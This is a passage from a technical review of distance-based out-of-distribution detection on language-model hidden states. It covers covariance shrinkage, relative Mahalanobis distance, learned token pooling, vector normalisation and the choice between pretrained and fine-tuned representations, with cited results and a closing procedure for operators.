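The distance score can use hidden states from the summariser's encoder or its decoder. An encoder score can be computed before the model writes anything, so an operator can stop early. A decoder score is computed from the tokens of the summary, so it also reflects what the model did with the article. Ren and colleagues found decoder scores better for summarisation and encoder scores better for translation, and they suggest that bad summaries look very different from good ones. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) also got their best results on question answering from encoder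 states. They averaged over real tokens only, leaving out the padding added to make short texts as long as the longest one in a batch.

The final layer may not be the best place to measure distance in decoder-only models, which include most current language models. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2025) cites evidence that middle layers may work better and that the best layer varies with the task. Its method, applied to Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, computes a distance at every layer, compresses these distances to ten numbers and fits a linear regression on them to predict answer quality. This requires graded answers, and the resulting score predicts errors. *X-Mahalanobis* (Wei, Wang et al., 2025) still measures novelty, using one distance computed from a weighted blend of layers, but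 it was tested on classifiers.

Choosing reference data is also harder for a general-purpose model, because its pretraining data are seldom public and the model may do badly on parts of them. The 2025 paper fits the mean and covariance only to tokens from answers that pass a quality check, much as Guérin and colleagues recommend leaving out inputs the model gets wrong. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) fits them to each task's training data. It treats the resulting distances as signs of how familiar an input is, rather than as the model's confidence in its response.

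### How much data a covariance matrix needs

A covariance matrix for d dimensions contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers, which is 295,296 for the 768 dimensions of the base version of RoBERTa. A matrix estimated from n reference examples can show variation in at most n − 1 directions. With 60 examples, the reference data seem not to vary in at least 709 directions, so the matrix has no inverse.

When the covariance matrix can't be inverted, the usual workaround is a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix in the directions where the reference vectors vary and gives the other directions no weight. Suppose the reference vectors have mean (0, 0), with variance 4 along the first axis and, because there are so few of them, 0 along the second. The point (0, 1) then gets a distance of 0, even though it differs from every reference vector along the second axis.

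Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much detection suffers when the covariance matrix is estimated from few examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples of each type of request in ROSTD, 60 in all, and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect out-of-scope requests. The AUROC was 0.850 with a covariance matrix estimated from those 60 examples, and 0.989 with the same model and a matrix estimated from about 30,000. The model had already learned features that separate in-scope from out-of-scope requests, and only the estimate of the features' spread was poor.

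Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples, which is still fewer than the number of dimensions. A detector can therefore rank inputs well without an invertible matrix, at least when the important differences lie in directions that the examples cover.

An operator with little data can regularise the matrix, which means pulling the estimate towards a simpler one. The diagonal estimator keeps the variance of each dimension and sets all correlations to zero. Shrinkage instead mixes the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction,

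Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr(Σ)/d) I,

where tr(Σ)/d is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. With α = 0.1, the variances 4 and 0 become 3.8 and 0.2, and the point (0, 1) now scores 5 instead of 0. A method by Ledoit and Wolf calculates α from the data. The table gives the AUROC with five examples per class. Talur and colleagues averaged each result over 20 random draws of examples.

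| Reference data | Examples | Plain covariance | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD, all classes | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.941 |

In the first three rows, the plain distance did worse than the classifier's confidence, but either correction made it better than the classifier's confidence. With 750 examples, the correction made little difference. A fixed α of 0.1 did as well as Ledoit and Wolf's calculated value, so α doesn't need careful tuning.

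Too little data also distorts the scale of the scores. If the hidden states are Gaussian with d dimensions, the n examples used for fitting have an average distance of d, while new familiar inputs have an average of d(n + 1)/(n − d − 2). With 768 dimensions and 1,500 examples, the average is about 1,580 for new inputs and 768 for the fitting examples. With 10,000 examples, the number Ren and colleagues used for summarisation, the average for new inputs is about 830. A threshold set from the fitting examples would flag far too many ordinary inputs, so it has to be set from reference data held back from the fit.

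### Subtracting a background distance

Some directions vary a lot in all text, and a large deviation along them says little about whether an input belongs to the reference domain. Ren and colleagues therefore apply the likelihood-ratio idea to hidden states. They fit a second Gaussian, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, to a broad background collection and define the relative Mahalanobis distance as

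RMD(z) = MD(z; μ, Σ) − MD(z; μ₀, Σ₀).

For summarisation the background is C4, a large collection of English web pages, and for translation it is ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs from the web.

Suppose the background in the two-dimensional example also has mean (0, 0) but has variance 4 in both directions. The point (3, 0) has a background distance of 9/4 = 2.25 and a relative distance of 0, because the reference articles vary as much in that direction as web pages do. The point (0, 1.5) has a background distance of 2.25/4 = 0.56 and a relative distance of 8.44, because a deviation of that size is ordinary for web pages but rare for the reference articles.

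Ren and colleagues read a negative score as a sign that an input is relatively close to the reference domain and a positive one as a sign that it is unfamiliar. The two Gaussians have equal density at a score of log(|Σ₀|/|Σ|) rather than zero, because the relative distance leaves out their determinants. In the example, this score is log 16 = 2.77, and at (3, 0), where the score is 0, the reference density is still four times the background density. Leaving out the determinants does not affect the ranking, but it is another reason to set the threshold from data.

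The decoder version applies the same steps to the vectors of the summaries. Ren and colleagues fit the reference Gaussian to summaries written by people and the background Gaussian to summaries that the model wrote for C4 pages. Web pages don't come with summaries, so using the model's own avoids having to collect them. The model's summaries of unfamiliar pages also tend to have the defects that a detector should flag.

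A builder who has both collections could also train a logistic regression to tell their vectors apart. If the two Gaussians have the same covariance, the squared terms in the relative distance cancel, leaving a linear score of the same form as the logistic regression's. If the covariances differ, the relative distance can also reflect differences in spread.

"Relative Mahalanobis distance" has another meaning in research on classifiers, where the background is a single Gaussian fitted to all the familiar classes together and so needs no outside data.

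### Neighbours, angles and mixtures

A single Gaussian fits badly when the reference data form separate clusters. If half the reference vectors lie close to −5 and half close to 5, the mean is 0, so a novel input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while familiar inputs have distances of about 1. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the same problem with gaps between clusters in image models.

The distance to the k-th nearest reference vector requires no assumption about the shape of the reference data, and it would be about 5 for the input at 0. But the operator has to store and search all the reference vectors. For 100,000 articles with 1,024 dimensions each, that is about 100 million numbers, compared with about a million for a covariance matrix. The distance also depends on k. Ren and colleagues used 1,000, which can make inputs on a familiar topic look remote if the topic has fewer than 1,000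 reference examples.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so vectors pointing the same way have a distance of 0 whatever their lengths. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that it detected unfamiliar inputs very well on Meta's LLaMA models. The paper attributes this to LLaMA's hidden states being spread evenly over directions, unlike those of BERT-style models, which crowd into a narrow cone. But *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the hidden states of transformer language models on familiar inputs as lying in a narrow cone too. It hypothesizes that the hidden states for unfamiliar inputs fall outside the cone. If so, cosine distance could work without an even spread.

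When hidden states crowd into similar directions, the cosine distances between them are small and hard to compare. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02. If the mean of the data is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have the largest possible cosine distance, 2. Mahalanobis distance already subtracts the mean.

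A Gaussian mixture models clusters as a weighted sum of Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. The score is the negative log of the total density. The distance to the nearest class mean is close to a special case in which all the Gaussians share one covariance. Separate covariances fit more flexibly, but each needs enough data to estimate. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that mixtures have worked in small image experiments with changes to training, but that attempts to add them to already trained classifiers on the scale of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, had not succeeded.

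Robust density estimation first projects the hidden states onto fewer dimensions. It then estimates the covariance from the most compact subset of the reference data, so that a few odd examples don't inflate it. In 2023 tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, it usually did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance. With BBC articles as the reference data, the version that used encoder states failed, while the plain distance gave the best results.

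### What averaging over tokens loses

All of these scores usually start from the average of a text's token vectors, and two very different texts can have the same average. *AP-OOD* gives an example with two-token texts and two-dimensional hidden states. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every novel text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a few strange tokens in a long text, as it does with perplexity.

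One remedy, used in the 2025 paper by Vazhentsev and colleagues, is to compute a distance for each token and average the distances. If the tokens in the toy example scatter around their centres with a standard deviation of 0.1, familiar tokens have an average squared distance of 2 and novel ones about 200. But this score misses a text with two tokens near (1, 1), since each token is ordinary on its own. Averaging the token vectors first would catch that text, because the averages for familiar texts all lie near (0, 0).

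*AP-OOD* instead learns how to weight the tokens. Its method starts from the fact that a Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along d directions wⱼ,

MD(z) = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz − wⱼᵀμ)².

For each direction wⱼ, the method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The weight of a token with hidden state zₛ is proportional to exp(β zₛᵀwⱼ), so tokens that point along wⱼ count for more. The method pools the tokens of the whole reference collection in the same way to get the value for comparison. If β is 0, all tokens count equally, and with d directions and texts of equal length the score is an ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

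With the direction w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of a familiar text in the toy example have dot products of 2 and −2 with w. Their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the pooled value is 0.982 × 2 − 0.018 × 2 = 1.93. The reference collection has the same pooled value, so the text scores 0. Both tokens of a novel text have a dot product of 0 with w, so its pooled value is 0 and its score is (0 − 1.93)² = 3.7.

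The method finds its directions by gradient descent on the reference data, with the language model frozen. Training minimises the average score of the reference texts minus Σⱼ log‖wⱼ‖². The second term stops the directions from shrinking to zero. The researchers gave the method as many parameters as a covariance matrix and trained it on 100,000 texts. The table shows the average AUROC over four novel collections for PEGASUS, the summariser, and over eight for an English-to-French translation model. Deep SVDD is a small network that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point.

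| Score | Summarisation, input | Summarisation, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | | 0.638 | | 0.723 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.710 | 0.744 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.697 | 0.692 |
| Learned pooling | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.748 | 0.774 |

On summarisation, the detector accepted 4.7% of the novel inputs when it accepted 95% of the BBC articles, compared with 27.8% for the next best method. With β set to 0 and the same training, the AUROC on inputs was only 0.841, so much of the improvement comes from weighting the tokens. On translation, the best version still accepted 70.4% of the novel inputs. Translation inputs are single sentences, so pooling can recover less from them, and several of the novel collections are close to the training data.

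On CNN and Daily Mail articles, *AP-OOD* reports an AUROC of 0.627 for the Mahalanobis distance on outputs, while Ren and colleagues had reported 0.944. Part of the gap may come from the reference Gaussian, which Ren and colleagues fitted to summaries written by people and *AP-OOD* appears to have fitted to summaries written by the model.

The method also needs some examples of text from outside the reference data. The researchers trained it on reference data alone but chose β and the number of directions by how well each version detected C4 pages. When they added 10,000 C4 pages as training examples of unfamiliar text, the AUROC on summarisation inputs rose to 0.999, compared with 0.997 for logistic regression and 0.933 for the relative distance. They could not compute the relative distance with fewer than 1,024 background pages, because its covariance matrix then has no inverse.

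On Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only language model, learned pooling had an average AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for the Mahalanobis distance. The reference data were the Pile, the broad collection on which the model was trained. The researchers inspected the learned weights and found it hard to trace a summary's strangeness to particular tokens, which makes it hard to tell from the weights why the method flags a text.

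### Why the distance works on some models and not on others

The same distance measure can work well on one model and badly on another of similar quality. The most detailed evidence comes from image classifiers. The error rates below are the share of novel images that a detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

Müller and Hein compared two classifiers trained on ImageNet. With SwinV2-B, which classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, the distance method mistook 58.2% of the novel images in a carefully cleaned test set for familiar ones. With a vision transformer that was 84.5% accurate, it mistook only 31.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to the lengths of the hidden-state vectors. In high dimensions, vectors from a Gaussian all have nearly the same length, but SwinV2-B's vary widely in length within and between classes, so a Gaussian describes them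 poorly.

When classes differ in spread, a shared covariance overstates distances from wide classes and understates distances from tight ones. Suppose one class has variance 9 along some direction, another has variance 1, and the shared estimate is 5. A familiar image 6 units from the centre of the wide class is two standard deviations out and scores 36/5 = 7.2. A novel image 3 units from the centre of the tight class is three standard deviations out but scores only 9/5 = 1.8.

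In SwinV2-B, images with short vectors received low scores whether they were familiar or not. Black or single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, which helps explain why measuring distance often fails to detect them. Glow also gave these images a high likelihood.

To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the scores. This cut SwinV2-B's error rate on the cleaned set from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 image models and five sets of novel images, the average error rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, with improvements for all but three models. Two of those three were trained with the same recipe as the successful vision transformer, whose vector lengths were already close to those expected under a Gaussian. The normalised distance also did better than nearest neighbours and cosine distance, which ignore length too, so the covariance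 adds information beyond direction.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) also studied image models in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, and argue that no single normalisation suits all of them. They divide each vector by its length raised to a power β (unrelated to the β in *AP-OOD*). For a vector of length 4, β = 0 leaves the length at 4, β = 0.5 makes it 2 and β = 1 makes it 1. A negative β makes long vectors even longer. The best β varied widely between models and sets of novel images.

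They looked for properties of the reference data that predict how well the distance detects unfamiliar inputs, and settled on the product of two numbers. The first is the local dimension, roughly the number of directions in which an image's 50 nearest neighbours spread out. The second is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Models with a lower product tended to have better detection.

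Their rule for choosing β uses the same product but is harder to justify. It picks the most pronounced turning point in the product as β changes. For most models that is a maximum, even though lower values were better in the comparison across models. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern across models need not hold within a single model. The benefit was small. Over 12 classifiers, the average error rate was 37.2% for the plain distance, 36.0% with vectors scaled to length 1, and 35.3% with the chosen β.

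The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so a variance of 0.0001 multiplies any squared deviation by 10,000. In their analysis of separate directions, such low-variance directions contributed most to detection in one vision transformer, while a few high-variance directions were enough in other models. Reducing the number of dimensions so that less data is needed, as robust density estimation does, could therefore discard the directions that matter. Models more than 10 points apart in accuracy could detect novelty equally well, so accuracy was not a guide to detection.

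None of these results comes from text, so they don't show whether normalisation helps language models as much. A builder can check the reference data for the same problem without any novel inputs. If the hidden states were Gaussian, their squared lengths would cluster around tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖². A much wider spread is a reason to try the distance on normalised vectors as well.

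## Choosing pretrained or fine-tuned representations

After fine-tuning a language model, an operator can compute a distance score from the hidden states of either the pretrained or the fine-tuned version. Even with the same reference data and formula, the two scores can flag completely different inputs as unfamiliar.

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, includes a clear example of fine-tuning making detection worse and another of it making detection better. The researchers set every threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs. With short film reviews (SST-2) as the reference data, the Mahalanobis distance on pretrained RoBERTa accepted 0.01% of long film reviews (IMDB), compared with 91% on fine-tuned RoBERTa. With some classes of CLINC150 requests as the reference data, the pretrained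 model accepted 73% of requests from the other classes, and the fine-tuned model accepted 12%.

### What fine-tuning does to the hidden states

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used angles to measure how fine-tuning changed RoBERTa's representations of posts from 20 newsgroups. They averaged the vectors of each group's posts to get a centre for each class. In the pretrained model, the class centres were on average 1.5 degrees apart and posts were 4.3 degrees from their own centre, so the 20 classes overlapped in a single cluster. After one pass through the training data in fine-tuning, the centres were 91 degrees apart and posts were 20 degrees from their own centre. Each class had become wider, but the gaps between classes had grown far more. Further training widened the gaps and tightened the clusters.

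Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150's 150 classes and found the class centres almost exactly at right angles to one another. The centres span at most 150 dimensions of RoBERTa's 768- or 1,024-dimensional hidden space. Familiar requests hardly vary in the remaining directions, so the Mahalanobis distance magnifies any deviation there. This suits out-of-scope detection, because out-of-scope requests deviated mostly in those directions. Pretrained RoBERTa showed no such clear pattern.

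Fine-tuning can also erase information, because the training objective rewards only features that help choose the label. Chen and colleagues saved copies of RoBERTa while fine-tuning it on SST-2, then trained small classifiers on each copy's hidden states to predict a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, sentiment accuracy rose, but both properties became harder to predict and detection of IMDB reviews as unfamiliar inputs got worse. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19, so length alone could nearly separate them.

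Fine-tuning makes long reviews harder to detect only if it shrinks their difference from short reviews relative to the other variation in the representations. Scaling down the whole direction that records length has no effect, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance. Suppose long reviews lie eight standard deviations from short ones along some direction, which gives a squared distance of 64. If fine-tuning leaves them only one standard deviation away, their squared distance falls to 1, similar to that of many short reviews.

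The parallel decline could be a coincidence, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the pretrained features during fine-tuning. The most effective one trains only the new classification layer first, then fine-tunes the whole model. Across four changes of source, it reduced the share of novel inputs accepted from 81% to 60%. That supports their explanation, but the original pretrained model accepted only 30%. For unseen classes, the same method raised the share accepted from 34% to 42%, so some of the features it preserved made detection harder.

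### Fine-tuned classifiers as detectors

Researchers first asked whether pretraining helps detection. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of model to classify SST-2 reviews as positive or negative. They then used the maximum softmax probability to detect text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions.

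Hendrycks and colleagues compared how well models distinguish novel inputs from film reviews. A model that only counts words had an average AUROC of 0.54, and an LSTM that started from pretrained word vectors had 0.49. The base version of BERT reached 0.88 and the large version of RoBERTa 0.89. On newsgroup posts, the word-counting model scored 0.17, because it was usually more confident about them than about film reviews. The ranking of the pretrained models depended on the measure. RoBERTa had a slightly higher AUROC than the large version of BERT, but catching 95% of the novel inputs meant flagging 43% of the film reviews with RoBERTa and 31% with BERT. Because all the pretrained models were fine-tuned, the experiment shows the value of pretraining but not whether to use hidden states from the pretrained or the fine-tuned version.

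Podolskiy and colleagues used hidden states to detect unfamiliar requests to digital assistants. They fine-tuned each model only on known classes of request. The table gives the AUROC for RoBERTa and, for comparison, for an LSTM-based likelihood ratio modeled on the method of Gangal and colleagues.

| Reference data | Mahalanobis distance | Maximum softmax probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
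| CLINC150 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.914 |
| ROSTD | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.977 |
| SNIPS | 0.976 | 0.953 | 0.835 |

On CLINC150, a detector set to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests also flagged 6.8% of in-scope requests when it used the distance and 11.6% when it used the softmax probability. Some of the remaining errors came from mistakes in the data. For example, CLINC150 labels one request for today's weather forecast as out of scope although the assistant has a weather class. Other errors came from requests close to a known class. For instance, the assistant can send text messages, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message". Podolskiy and colleagues also warn that overfitting the classifier could spoil the geometry that the distance depends on.

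### New subjects and unseen classes

Uppaal and colleagues questioned whether to start by fine-tuning on the task, which seemed the obvious choice by 2021. They compared RoBERTa before and after ten epochs of fine-tuning, using the same distances and reference data. In most of their tests, the novel inputs came from a different dataset. In the last row of the table, the familiar and novel inputs are news items from the same collection but belong to different classes. The figures are AUROCs.

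| Reference data | Novel inputs | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Neighbours, pretrained | Neighbours, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE sentence pairs | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Newsgroup posts | CLINC150 requests | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB reviews | 0.990 | 0.961 | 0.988 | 0.951 |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
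| News, some classes | News, other classes | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

The pretrained model detected every change of dataset better than the fine-tuned model did. It places each dataset in its own cluster, so text from another dataset lands far from all the reference data. Fine-tuning splits the familiar dataset's cluster by class, and text from another dataset can then land between the classes. But news items about unseen subjects fall inside the pretrained model's single cluster of news, where the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance. Nearest neighbours, which don't assume a Gaussian cluster, recovered much of the difference.

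Some of the perfect scores may depend heavily on text length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than assistant requests, so a detector can separate the two without using any information about their subject. Saghir's spam detector lost nearly all its ability to tell familiar texts from novel ones once the two were the same length. None of these figures shows how well a pretrained model would detect an unfamiliar text that matched the reference data in length and format.

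Uppaal and colleagues also looked for ways to get a good classifier and a good detector from the same model. Stopping fine-tuning early helped a little. In one comparison, the detection AUROC on RTE was 0.955 after one pass over the training data and 0.919 after ten. Freezing the model and training only a classification layer on top preserves the pretrained hidden states, but the classifier reached 61% accuracy after 100 passes, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning after ten.

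### Fine-tuning with a margin between classes

Another option is to change the training objective so that the classes end up more compact. In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen added a second loss to the usual classification loss. For two inputs with hidden states h₁ and h₂, the loss is based on

- ‖h₁ − h₂‖² if the inputs belong to the same class,
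- max(0, ξ − ‖h₁ − h₂‖²) if they belong to different classes.

Training pulls members of the same class together and pushes members of different classes apart until the squared distance between them exceeds the margin ξ, which is the largest squared distance between two members of the same class in the current batch. If ξ is 9, two inputs from different classes add 5 to the loss when their squared distance is 4, and nothing when it is 12.

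The experiments used the large version of RoBERTa and four reference datasets, with novel inputs taken from other tasks. With the Mahalanobis distance and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the extra loss cut the average share of novel inputs accepted from 7.3% to 1.7%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. In a harder test, which held out one class of a dataset and treated it as novel, the AUROC rose only from 0.755 to 0.766 on a set of question types and from 0.772 to 0.785 on newsgroup posts. Compact clusters make inputs from other tasks easier to detect, but inputs from an unseen class in the same dataset can still fall inside a known class's cluster.

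### Keeping both versions

Chen and colleagues wanted a detector for operators who don't know which kind of change to expect. They computed the distance with each version of the model, standardised both with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the distances on held-out familiar inputs, and averaged them:

score(x) = ½ [(MD_pre(x) − μ_pre)/σ_pre + (MD_ft(x) − μ_ft)/σ_ft].

Suppose familiar inputs have an average distance of 800 with a standard deviation of 50 in the pretrained model, and 900 with a standard deviation of 200 in the fine-tuned one. Averaging the standardised distances gives a novel input with distances of 1,000 and 900 a score of ½ (4 + 0) = 2, and a familiar input with distances of 800 and 1,100 a score of ½ (0 + 1) = 0.5. Without standardising, both inputs would score 950.

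The experiments used the base version of RoBERTa on eight pairs of datasets, four with a changed source and four with unseen classes. The table gives the share of novel inputs that each detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

| Detector | Changed source | Unseen classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.9% | 56.9% | 72.9% |
| Distance, pretrained model | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% |
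| Distance, fine-tuned model | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% |
| Distance, fine-tuned with margin loss | 51.7% | 37.6% | 44.6% |
| Both distances, standardised and averaged | 36.9% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

Combining the scores from the pretrained and fine-tuned versions gave the best average across the two kinds of change and came close to the best on each. Averaging over five separately fine-tuned models still accepted 55.4% of novel inputs, so the benefit comes from the difference between the two versions rather than from having more models. Joining the two versions' hidden-state vectors before measuring distance did much worse on unseen classes than averaging their scores.

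Even so, 36.5% is a high share of novel inputs to accept, and results varied widely around that average. With toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments as the reference data, the combination accepted 86% of tweets. The pretrained distance did a little better, accepting 74%.

### Larger models

RoBERTa and BERT read a whole text at once and learned by filling in missing words, whereas most current language models read from left to right and learned by predicting the next token. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, by Liu, Zhan and colleagues, tested left-to-right models in 2023, using the last token's hidden state from Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. With newsgroup posts or film reviews as the reference data and other datasets as novel inputs, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every frozen model.

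Unseen classes were again harder to detect, and here size helped. The researchers took banking and travel requests from CLINC150, treated half the classes in each group as familiar and half as novel, and measured the cosine distance to the familiar examples.

| Model | Banking AUROC | Travel AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, frozen | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| 13B, frozen | 0.903 | 0.922 |
| 30B, frozen | 0.910 | 0.928 |
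| 65B, frozen | 0.956 | 0.976 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 0.964 | 0.978 |

Fine-tuning the smallest model improved detection slightly more than making it nine times larger. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, to teach the model to write the name of the correct class. On the far comparisons, the fine-tuned model did as well as the pretrained one. Replacing the output layer with a classifier and training that instead, as the RoBERTa studies did, made detection worse. In the researchers' plots, training the model to write the label formed class clusters but kept them well away from unfamiliar text.

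Fine-tuning improved detection based on confidence even more. With newsgroup posts as the reference data, it raised the AUROC of the 7B model's maximum softmax probability from 0.441 to 0.959. The frozen score was low because a frozen model often fails to name any of the classes.

The cosine distance that Liu and colleagues recommend has an advantage mainly when samples are small. With one example per class, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.5 everywhere, since one example shows no variation within a class, while the cosine distance scored 0.905 on banking requests and 0.991 on newsgroup posts. With all the training data, the two were within 0.006 of each other on both banking and travel. The explanation based on evenly spread embeddings also needs qualifying. On CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between two sentences was much lower in LLaMA 7B (0.47) than in RoBERTa (0.9991), but an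 even spread would give a value close to 0.

More recent work has returned to frozen models. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested BERT and three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. They averaged each text's token vectors and used no class labels. One detector measured the Mahalanobis distance from a new vector to a single mean. The other used a small diffusion model, trained on the reference vectors, to check whether the density around a new vector had its usual local shape. The CLINC150 test uses out-of-scope requests as novel inputs, and the SST test uses film reviews as reference data and other collections as novel inputs.

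| Frozen model | CLINC150, distance | CLINC150, local shape | SST, distance | SST, local shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The two detectors performed more alike as the models grew, and Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less with a strong model. An operator with such a model can therefore start with the simple distance. Larger models were clearly better at detecting out-of-scope requests, but when the dataset changed, even the largest Qwen3 model scored below BERT.

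Their case against fine-tuning is weaker than the title suggests. The fine-tuned systems in their comparison are BERT models from *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021), which were adapted to familiar text without class labels. The best of these scored 0.821 on CLINC150, below the frozen Qwen3 4B's 0.903, but beat it on SST with 0.981. They did not fine-tune Qwen3 itself. Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained with labels, reached 0.984 on CLINC150 with less than a tenth of Qwen3 4B's parameters. The data splits may differ slightly, but a gap that wide suggests that labels are still worth using when an operator has them.

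Operators without access to hidden states can instead ask a commercial model whether a request fits any known class. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude caught 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests this way, while fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1%. Their F1 scores, 85.0 for Claude and 73.0 for RoBERTa, imply that about 84% of the requests Claude flagged were out of scope, compared with about 98% for RoBERTa. Part of RoBERTa's lower recall may therefore come from a stricter threshold, which an operator could loosen.

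Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using a "none of these" option. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), training a model only to sort requests into classes made it answer "yes" too readily and avoid fallback options. Its accuracy on a broad set of other decisions fell from 81.4% to 74.9%.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from testing on different kinds of novel inputs. "Near perfect" in Uppaal and colleagues' title refers to detecting text from another dataset, and their news experiment gives the opposite result. Podolskiy and colleagues, who found fine-tuning essential, tested only requests outside a list of classes. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on one model and reproduced both findings.

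The training objective explains why fine-tuning harms the detection of unfamiliar inputs much more in one study than in another. Training RoBERTa as a classifier for ten epochs damaged its ability to detect inputs from a different source. Training with a margin between classes reduced the damage, and training LLaMA to generate the labels as text avoided it on the datasets that Liu and colleagues tried. Comparisons of fine-tuned models are therefore not very informative unless they state how the models were trained.

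Detection also depends on how researchers extract a vector from the model. Uppaal et al. and Chen et al. both used the vector of RoBERTa's first token. When Chen et al. instead averaged all the tokens of the first and last layers, the pretrained model accepted 47.5% of inputs from unseen classes, down from 70.7%, but got somewhat worse at detecting a changed source. A pretrained model's weak result may therefore come from using only the first token's vector.

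Model size has no consistent effect across model families. Larger LLaMA and Qwen3 models did better on unseen classes, but in Chen and colleagues' tests the pretrained large version of RoBERTa did worse than the base version on both kinds of change. For image models, Janiak and colleagues found that the relative Mahalanobis distance, with all the familiar classes together as the background, gave the largest gains over the plain distance when a model was pretrained but not fine-tuned. In some cases it brought such models level with their fine-tuned counterparts. None of these studies tested it on unseen classes of text.

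### A procedure for choosing

An operator can settle the question with a small experiment on the system's own data.

1. Collect two sets of test inputs, one from other subjects or sources and one from the same subject but outside the task. If the reference data have labels, leaving out a few classes during fine-tuning gives a cheap version of the same-subject set. Match the lengths of familiar and novel texts as far as possible.
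2. Start with the model that will answer the questions, because its hidden states are already available. Try the average of the token vectors and the last token's vector, at a middle layer and a late one, with a regularised Mahalanobis distance. Add cosine distance if there are only a few examples per class. Use the model at the numerical precision it will run at. Rounding LLaMA 7B's weights to 8 bits lowered its AUROC on film reviews from 0.991 to 0.955.
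3. If that model is fine-tuned, compute the same scores with its pretrained version. Refit the mean and covariance for each version, since vectors from one are not comparable with vectors from the other. Save a few early copies during fine-tuning and test those too.
4. Compare the versions separately on the two sets, since an average can hide a complete failure on one of them. Keep only the pretrained version if it does at least as well on both, or if inputs from the same subject are never out of scope. Keep only the fine-tuned version if other subjects cannot reach the system, for example because an earlier filter removes them.
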